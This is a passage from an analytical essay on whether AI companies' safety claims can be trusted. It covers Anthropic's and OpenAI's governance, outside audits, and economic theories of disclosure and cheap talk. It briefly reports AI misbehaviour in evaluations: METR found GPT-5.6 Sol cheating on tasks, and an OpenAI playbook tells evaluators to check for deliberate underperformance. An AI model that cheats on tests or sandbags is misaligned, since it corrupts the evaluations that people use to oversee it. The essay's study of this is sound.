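Anthropic's business plan shows the same split between what a company wants every company to do and what it will do alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, its stock-market filing centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei wrote in his September essay that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and he called for a speed limit on it in his November essay. These positions are consistent if Anthropic wants every company to hold back but won't do so by itself. They also mean that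 investors are buying shares in a company whose chief executive wants the law to restrain its plan.

A company gives better evidence of responsibility when it accepts a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic committed on its own to letting in outside evaluators, and by November it had begun working with them. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI spends more than it earns, and the decision delayed its access to capital, though it also let the company keep its accounts private.

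In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei opposes weakening tort liability, the law that lets victims sue, and says that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter rules than Congress does. A company seeking only cheap, predictable regulation would want the opposite. However, Anthropic's own leaked draft bill would have overridden much state law, so the bill it lobbies for will be better evidence than the essay.

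### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic's structure also offers a reason for confidence, because it gives power over the board to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of share, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to rise gradually. They can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

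If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees would have to act through those directors. The directors could vote to delay the release, or replace a chief executive who refused. The Trust also advises the board and leadership. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company must warn the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The pseudonymous author presumes this warning gives the trustees time to intervene.

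Directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when the company announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan. They lost that majority when one of them resigned in May, and the trustees still had not replaced him in early October. As loops shows, this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, under rules that let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. For at least four months, he could have decided a vote that split the board along those lines.

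Others can also change or overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before Anthropic sold shares to the public, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It quotes Morley and colleagues, who call this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. In October, loops could not find this mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

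The public offering then moved power toward the founders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees get a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but he expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

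This structure protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than it protects the public from a mistake by the founders. Investors who wanted a faster release couldn't simply vote out the board. But if the founders and most of the staff believed a model was safe, five trustees who disagreed might not prevail for long.

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first ones. He found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask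 whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

### A duty that outsiders can hardly enforce

The legal duty of a public benefit corporation is supposed to help in such a conflict. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. If an AI company is a public benefit corporation, its directors can likewise defend an expensive delay as part of their job.

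The law allows the companies to put safety first but does much less to require it. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, which is harder to measure than profit. A board could argue that releasing a model quickly will cure diseases, or that delaying it will help China, and a court would have trouble showing that the board had struck the balance wrongly. Delaware's corporation statute also allows only shareholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balancing duty. A person harmed by a model might sue for the injury, but couldn't ask a court to enforce the company's mission.

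There is little precedent to go on, because few public benefit corporations are on the stock market and those that are, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kreps thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

### OpenAI's foundation and the test of November 2023

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit with more direct authority. Stokel-Walker reports that under the October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe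 enough to release.

The foundation's 26% stake in the business was worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that O'Brien reported. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with that overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly separated the people closest to safety from the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

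OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its ultimate power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal.

The board had the legal authority it needed, but it lost because the company could not function if its staff and investors refused to accept the decision. The 2025 restructuring did not change that. The committee's power to halt a single release may be easier to use, since it doesn't require removing a popular chief executive, but Stokel-Walker gives no example of the committee blocking a release. Aprill says it is hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

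### Staff who can object or leave

The 2023 revolt shows how much power employees have, and some of them want to use it to slow AI down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. About six weeks later, Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter's website. The idea therefore had wide support among staff before the chief executives endorsed it in public, though the order of events doesn't prove that employees changed Amodei's mind.

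The signatures are good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that those insiders would stop a release. An employee gives up much less by asking the government to help every company slow down than by resigning or refusing to work on a model. Staff who own shares also have a reason to want a rapid launch. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, and Anthropic's employees may be able to help the founders overrule the Trust. How freely employees can warn outsiders depends partly on whistleblower law.

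Researchers' power also depends on how much the companies need them. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top relies on companies competing for scarce researchers. As AI does more of the work of building new AI, a company will lose less when a worried researcher leaves.

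## The case for replacing trust with checking

Outsiders could argue for years about whether Altman or Amodei would give up profit for safety without seeing evidence that settled it. Some people therefore set motives aside and ask which of a company's claims outsiders can check. They want informational substitutes for trust, which let someone check a claim without relying on the honesty of whoever makes it.

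For AI, the idea goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The project began with a 2019 workshop on trust in general, and the authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google, gradually narrowed it to claims that outsiders could verify. They compare AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep planes safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

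These authors were not especially cynical about the companies. One of them, Haydn Belfield, said in an announcement by CSER, a research center in Cambridge, that almost all AI developers want to act responsibly but haven't known what concrete steps to take. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he helped lead the report, has since co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that people can agree on the need for audits without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because companies shouldn't "check their own homework" whatever the level of danger.

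### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and his 2020 co-authors call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if evidence can make it more or less likely, even without making it certain. A company's promise to delete customers' data after 30 days is verifiable if someone can inspect its servers, but a promise to "act in society's interests" is not, because almost any conduct could fit it.

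They sort the tools for checking claims into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their conduct visible. Examples are outside audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for reporting faults, and shared records of accidents.
- Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular AI system. They include logs of how a company built and used it, methods for studying its internal workings, and ways to compute on private data without exposing it.
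- Hardware mechanisms use the computers themselves. Secure chips can protect a model or confirm what software is running, and exact records of computing power can show what a company has been doing with its machines. The authors also want governments to buy computing power for academics, who otherwise can't afford to test large models.

The paper also uses a method from nuclear and aviation safety, in which engineers split a large claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence and an argument. Readers can then see that any unsupported claim is an assumption.

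Verification could also ease the cooperation problem Askell and her co-authors described. But Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give companies reasons to behave well.

### Taking one safety claim apart

Suppose a company announces, "We tested this model for biological weapons risk before release and it fell below our threshold." The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) makes almost this claim, rating the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". For the announcement to be true, the company must have run the test properly on the model it released, reported the result accurately, and set the threshold before it had the result.

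*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for how a company should report tests of its models' chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those criteria. Seven of the 28 were not met by any report for any test. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and some other companies had published none for their main models.

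Anyone can look up a public test, but a private one is harder to confirm. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described 33 questions about bioweapons but gave no example, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts. A sample question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped, though it wouldn't prove that the other 32 existed. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report.

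The company must also have tested the model it released. Companies sometimes test an earlier version while training continues, and that version may be less capable than the final one. The report should therefore name the exact version tested, but outsiders also need a way to check that it matches the one the public uses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors compare the two using statistical signatures, which are patterns that distinguish one model from another. Secure chips or mathematical proofs might eventually make this check possible without an auditor seeing the model.

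The hardest part to judge is whether the company ran the test properly. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had reported nothing false, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers of OpenAI's report would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

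A model can also score badly because the tester gave it too few tools or too little computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound, report the tools, budget and safeguards they used, and check whether the model cheated, refused to answer or underperformed on purpose. Beam's developer disclosed that it ran the knowledge questions without tools, so readers can at least see that the scores don't cover use with web search.

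An outsider can check a reported test result without repeating the whole test. If a company had falsified one grade in ten on a long test, an auditor who regraded 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false grade. Regrading wouldn't reveal a bad run that the company left out, so the auditor also needs the full list of runs.

Fixing the threshold in advance is probably the easiest part to prove, but the threshold has to refer to a test score. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI defined its "High" level of biological danger as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe harm, which doesn't imply any particular score. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but applied the extra safeguards as a precaution. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a stricter rule, in which a company registers with an outsider beforehand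 that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would rule out expert-level skill. None of the three reports from 2025 stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

| What has to be true | Weakest disclosure that lets an outsider check it | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test existed before release | For a public test, its name, version and date of use. For a private test, the questions and dated records, shown to an outside body that publishes a statement | The questions may have little to do with making a weapon |
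| The company ran it on the released model | The exact version tested, with enough access to compare it with the public one | The company may change the model or its filters later |
| The company ran it properly | The prompts, tools, budget, safeguards and scoring rules, with access to repeat a sample | A skilled attacker may get more out of the model |
| The result was as reported | A full list of runs, with a random sample of answers and grades open to an outsider | The company may have left runs off the list |
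| The company fixed the threshold in advance | A dated statement, lodged with an outsider before the test, of which scores would lead to which conclusion | The threshold may be too high |

Even if every row is correct, the model may still be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only the reporting, so a company could meet it in full while describing a bad test. Experts must still judge how a quiz score relates to a real weapon, but with this information those outside the company can do so too.

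### Publishing the weights

A company can let outsiders check much of this at once by publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, retrain it and try to remove its safeguards. The company can't change a copy that someone else has downloaded, so two testers can be sure they are examining the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions among the advantages of evaluating open models, along with repeatable attack methods and review by the research community.

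The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, reported that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability, so neither government had to rely on Z.ai's claims about what the model could do.

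Published weights don't show what data the company trained on, which tests it ran before release, when it set its thresholds or whether its staff objected. They help most with the middle rows of the table, where an outsider can rerun a test on the released model, and hardly at all with the threshold. To rerun a test, the outsider also needs its questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an openly released model from Meta, concludes that the release is unlikely to add to the risk of biological catastrophe, but outsiders can repeat only some of the tests it relies on, because the others are private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should also be open about how they manage risk, but that they may currently have little incentive to be.

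The larger drawback of publishing a model is that nobody can recall the copies. If a tester finds after a month that the model can help make a pathogen, the company can't withdraw it, and criminals can remove its safeguards as easily as the tester did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's warning that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Publication therefore gives outsiders excellent evidence, but too late for them to stop the release.

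Companies can avoid this by giving a few outsiders deep access first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access, from asking the model questions with little background information to examining its internals with full documentation. They write that evaluators often get limited access and little time. Private access seems better for a model with dangerous abilities, but then the public must rely on what those few evaluators report.

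### Does checking only move the trust?

Someone who can't run a biological test has to believe the person who did. O'Neill made this point about financial auditors, and it is a serious objection to replacing trust with checking, because outsiders gain very little if they have to trust the checker as completely as they once trusted the company.

An outside evaluation can still depend partly on trusting the company, as with the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR had access to the final model and its raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.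 METR did not consider any figure robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. These limits are public because OpenAI gave METR access and METR described the terms, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI is less honest than a company that gives no outside evaluators access.

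Defenders of checking reply that outsiders can spread their trust over several parties with different interests. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a group of expert organizations could audit a company, and that government and civil society could hold the auditors accountable. In 2026 they proposed a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. They also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word.

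If three checkers each have a 20% chance of missing or hiding a false claim, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. But if they all rely on the same false answer from the company, they will tend to fail together, and the risk could be close to 20% again. Extra checkers therefore help most when they have separate evidence as well as separate interests. An insurer who would pay for an accident has a reason to look hard for faults, and CAISI has little reason to flatter a Chinese company. CAISI might have a reason to be harsh, but other testers can download the same weights and dispute its findings. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) added a second team, but its interests were not very different from CAISI's.

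Outsiders still have to believe that the checkers are not all mistaken or colluding, but that takes less trust than believing a single company's assurance about its own product.

### Where the three views part

People who expect profit to win, people who expect companies to act responsibly and people who would rather check disagree on several points that evidence can help to settle:

- Are a company's own safety reports informative? If profit decides what goes into them, a reassuring report is close to advertising. If customers, courts and staff punish dishonesty, it is worth something even before anyone checks it. Advocates of checking would judge each claim separately, by how easily an outsider could expose it as false.
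- Do promises hold once they become expensive? Confidence in the companies depends heavily on this. A record of promises kept only while they were cheap would fit the profit view better.
- Can outsiders see enough, and stay independent of the company that lets them in? Checking fails without both, and they pull against each other when the company controls access. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this tension, along with the "Volkswagen problem" of designing tests that a company can't cheat, as the carmaker did with its diesel emissions.
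- Can anyone make lying costly? Some claims will stay uncheckable, and for those an outsider has to ask what the company would lose if an employee, a court or a later accident revealed the truth.

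## When a company's own safety report is evidence

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then its developer publishes a report rating the risk as low. How much the report should change the reader's mind depends on how often an unsafe model would get the same rating. If 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones are rated low risk, then out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 175 would get that rating and 95 of those would be safe. The reader's confidence that the model is safe should therefore rise from 50% to about 54%. If outside checks cut the share of unsafe models rated low risk to 24%, the reader's confidence should rise to 95 in 119, or about 80%.

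By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is about 1.2 in the first case (95/80) and about 4 in the second (95/24). The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it changes nobody's mind. If a company would publish a reassuring report about any model it built, its reports are neutral, even when the model is safe and every sentence is accurate.

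A good safety report is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been unlikely to get one. The profit motive weakens this evidence by raising the chance that an unsafe model gets a good report. Checks, honest staff and penalties can lower that chance, so the profit motive doesn't make the report worthless.

Readers can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the model is safe. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that it was safe would raise that estimate to only about 31% after the stronger report.

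Extra tests, like extra outside checkers, add little evidence if they are all wrong in the same cases. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a reader's confidence in a safety claim from 50% to about 85%, but ten tests that a model can fool in the same way would raise it only to about 54%.

Selective reporting can make a good safety test nearly useless as evidence. Suppose an unsafe model has a 24% chance of passing any one test, and the company can run six different tests and publish only one that the model passed. If the results are independent, the model has about an 81% chance of passing at least one, so a published pass barely helps the reader tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

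### When the company designs the test

A company can also persuade a careful reader without hiding anything, because it chooses which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks the investigation but must report whatever it finds. Suppose he picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge, reasoning correctly from a truthful report, convicts them all.

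Suppose a hospital is 50% sure that a model is safe and will buy it once it is 80% sure. If every safe model and a quarter of unsafe models would pass the developer's test, a pass raises the hospital's confidence to exactly 80%. The developer has no commercial reason to build a test that catches more. If the hospital insisted on 95%, the developer would need a test that let through only about one unsafe model in nineteen. Demanding readers can therefore get better tests, provided they know how often an unsafe model would pass. Hardly anyone has a good estimate of that for dangerous abilities in new models.

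### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. "We take safety extremely seriously" is an example. If a company wants outsiders to believe its model is safe whatever the truth, it will choose whichever words work best, and outsiders who understand this will ignore them. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) calls this outcome a "babbling equilibrium" and notes that every cheap-talk game has one. It is the only kind of equilibrium when the speaker wants the same yes-or-no decision in all circumstances.

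Talk can still carry information if the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased but well-informed speaker can credibly reveal which range the truth falls in, though not the exact value. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Outsiders want their confidence to match it, and the company wants their confidence to be 10 points too high. The company can then credibly convey only whether safety is below or above 30. Outsiders who hear "low" will assume 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" will assume 65, the middle of the upper range.

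If outsiders take "low" to mean a score of 15 out of 100 and "high" to mean 65, a company whose model scores 29 but who wants them to believe 39 will report "low", because 15 is 24 points from 39 and 65 is 26 points away. If the model scores 31, the company wants outsiders to believe 41, which is closer to 65, so it reports "high". If it wanted them to believe a score only 2 points above the true one, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. With a gap of 25 points or more, its report could convey nothing.

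The company in this example doesn't want people to trust it without limit, perhaps because it would suffer if they used a dangerous model carelessly. A company's private assurance to a hospital about leaked records might fit the example, since a leak would hurt both of them. The example applies much less well to a public assurance about a disaster that would mostly harm strangers.

Comparisons are another exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller can credibly reveal which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a school might believe a developer that says which of its two models is safer for children, even if the school would have no reason to believe a claim that both are safe. But Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because a slight preference between the two goods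 could decide what the seller tells the customer. A developer would have such a preference if it earned more from one of the models.

Published safety documents are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and statements that the speaker can withhold but cannot falsify at the other. A system card contains some of both, since the score on a named public test is easy to check and a sentence about the company's culture is not. Possible fines for false statements move more of the card's contents away from cheap talk.

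### How silence becomes bad news

When readers can check whatever a company publishes, they can also learn from what it leaves out. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but can stay silent. If the box held three apples, the seller would gain by announcing "at least three". So a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

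The same reasoning applies to many firms whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If none of them discloses at first, buyers value each at the average, 50. Any firm above 50 then gains by publishing its quality. Once those firms have published, the rest average only 25, so every firm above 25 has a reason to publish too.

| Round | Quality of the silent firms | What buyers assume of a silent firm | Who gains by publishing |
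| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Firms above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Firms above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Firms above 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Firms above 6.25 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | Firms above 0.8 |

Economists call this unravelling. It can happen at once, because a buyer who can follow the argument will assume the worst of any silent firm. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and a firm's best response to it is to disclose everything. Even a firm with a quality of 10 publishes, since buyers would otherwise take it for a 0. This doesn't require a law mandating disclosure, but it does require something that stops firms from lying.

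The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, "at least six apples" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Likewise, if a developer says only that its model scored "below 60%" on a test of bioweapons knowledge, a suspicious reader should assume it scored 59%.

### Why companies can still keep quiet

Reed and colleagues found that frontier AI companies leave gaps even in some of their more detailed reports. According to the theory, a company could leave such gaps for several reasons, only some of which reflect badly on it.

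Unravelling works only if readers can check a company's claims at some point, even if only after buying. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient can look up, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A company with an excellent safety culture can't easily prove it, so readers shouldn't hold its silence on the subject against it or give much weight to its announcements.

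Disclosure can also be expensive. Suppose it costs every firm the equivalent of 10 points of quality. A firm of quality 20 would then net 10 by publishing. If all the firms below 20 stay silent, buyers will value them at 10 on average, so 20 is the dividing line between publishing and silence. Buyers still think less of a firm that stays silent, but they no longer assume it is the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs prevent unravelling only if they are so high that some firms would do better being taken for the worst than publishing. In this example, a firm of quality 5 would net −5 by publishing, which is worse than the 0 it would get if buyers assumed it was worthless.

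When an AI company discloses a danger, it may reveal how to make a pathogen or help a competitor. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the economist Haotian Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous ability in its own AI system. If it publishes a warning, people can defend themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up to catch up.

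In Ding's model, a laboratory warns if the benefit to it is at least the cost of preparing the warning plus the expected loss from its rival's speeding up. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the rival is certain to speed up, causing a loss of 8 to a laboratory with an advanced project and 4 to one with a less advanced project. The advanced laboratory will then warn only if preparation costs at most 2, and the less advanced one if it costs at most 6. If preparation costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the advanced laboratory warns 10% of the time and the less advanced one 30%. Outsiders would therefore hear less often from the laboratory with the more valuable lead, which is also more likely to have found something dangerous.

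### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Silence hurts a firm only if readers hold it against the firm. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a number from one to five and either showed it to the other player, the receiver, or kept it hidden. The sender couldn't show a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. The unravelling argument implies that receivers should take silence to mean a one, and that senders with any higher number should show it.

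The senders disclosed good numbers but withheld bad ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if senders hide ones and twos, and these are equally common, the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a two does better by hiding it, so the receivers' trust gives senders a reason to keep withholding low numbers.

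This is good evidence that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free and lying is impossible. It is weaker evidence about how specialists read a system card. Specialists who have read dozens of them know which tests other companies report and can notice when one is missing, while a casual reader may not know that a biology test exists. Milgrom's result depends on readers detecting that a firm has withheld something, and a public checklist, like the one Reed and colleagues used, makes this easier.

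Even professional investors, who have money at stake, may read too little into a company's silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents a model in which share prices don't fully reflect what that silence implies, and tests it on managers' earnings forecasts. When investors make this mistake, companies are under less pressure to disclose information, so they disclose less.

Feedback is also harder to get in AI safety than in the experiment or the stock market. A company that withholds an earnings forecast still publishes its actual earnings within months. An expert who isn't suspicious enough about a missing biology test may never find out, because the model may be dangerous for years before anyone misuses it. I expect specialists to be more suspicious than the players in the experiment, but they have few chances to learn how suspicious to be.

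### The incentive not to look

A company can't disclose a result it doesn't have. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) proposed two theories of why managers withhold information that wouldn't help a competitor. In the theory that later economists adopted most, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

When a few firms have no test results to publish, many others can hide poor ones. Suppose 100 firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 25 of them haven't tested their products, so they don't know their own quality. The other 75 publish their results only if they are above 33. The silent firms are then the 25 untested ones, which average 50, and 25 that are hiding poor results, which average about 17. Silent firms therefore average about 33, so none of those hiding a result would gain by publishing it. If only four of the 100 firms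 were untested, the cutoff would still be about 17, and 16 firms could hide their results.

If readers accept "we haven't tested for that" as an innocent explanation, a company has a reason to avoid tests it might fail. A law that requires companies to publish their results can make this worse. Suppose a test costs $10 million and the model has an even chance of passing. Compared with having no result, publishing a pass would add $30 million to profits and publishing a failure would subtract $20 million. If the company may withhold a failure without losing any profit, the test is worth $15 million on average, so the company runs it. If the company must publish either way, the test is worth only $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't run it.

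Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyze whether firms should have to disclose what they know. Customers benefit from that knowledge, but firms test less if they must disclose the results. If firms can withhold bad results, they test more, so customers hear more good news. Either rule can be better, depending on how much testing costs and how much good and bad news are each worth.

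Enforcement has the same two effects. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm that may be fined if an inspector catches it concealing information. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting overall, but also discourages the firm from looking for information.

The worry is serious but easy to overstate for AI, because a developer has other reasons to test a model, such as finding out whether it works and avoiding accidents that would hurt the company. Some tests have few of these benefits, however. For example, a company learns little about whether customers will like a model by testing whether it could help a terrorist make a virus.

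The most direct remedy is to require companies to run the test as well as disclose the result. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too, because a duty to disclose could no longer discourage firms from testing. But regulators know less than firms do about what to test. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule for AI could have the same weakness if it required a biology test without specifying the computing budget or the tools.

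Strict liability is another possible remedy. If firms always compensate injured customers in full, customers no longer need to know the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure stops mattering. Firms still have a reason to learn the risk, because they need to know what to charge. But strict liability doesn't work for disasters that would bankrupt the company, as in Shavell's earlier analysis, or for victims who were never customers.

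A company can also choose to make a missing result much harder to excuse as ignorance by naming, in its safety framework, the tests it will run before each release. If a result is then missing, readers can fairly assume that the company either broke its promise or disliked the result. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" can still plead ignorance.

### Signals that a careless company would not copy

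Readers who can't check a company's claim directly may be able to learn from what the company does. In Milgrom's summary, the economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that talented workers signal their talent to employers by getting more higher education than less talented workers do. This works only if education is cheaper or easier for the more talented workers, so that the others don't find it worth copying them.

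For an AI company, the signal might be to let outside evaluators examine a model for a month and publish what they find. Suppose a company would gain $100 million if outsiders believed its model was safe. A careful company might expect the evaluators' findings to cost it $20 million in delays and repairs, while a careless one might expect $200 million. Only the careful company would let the evaluators in, so outsiders could learn something from the invitation even before reading the findings. A $20 million advertising campaign about safety would cost both companies the same, so outsiders couldn't use it to tell which company had been careful.

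*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that game-theoretic work on AI policy would benefit from considering signals like this. In Askell and her co-authors' cooperation game, a credible sign of good intentions would raise p, the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful.

A warranty can work similarly. Grossman notes that a customer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If a seller offers less than full cover against breakdowns, buyers will suspect that the car is bad. An AI company could likewise promise to pay business customers for losses if its coding agent deletes their files, and a refusal would give customers reason to doubt the agent. But the company can't credibly promise to cover a catastrophe if the losses would exceed its assets.

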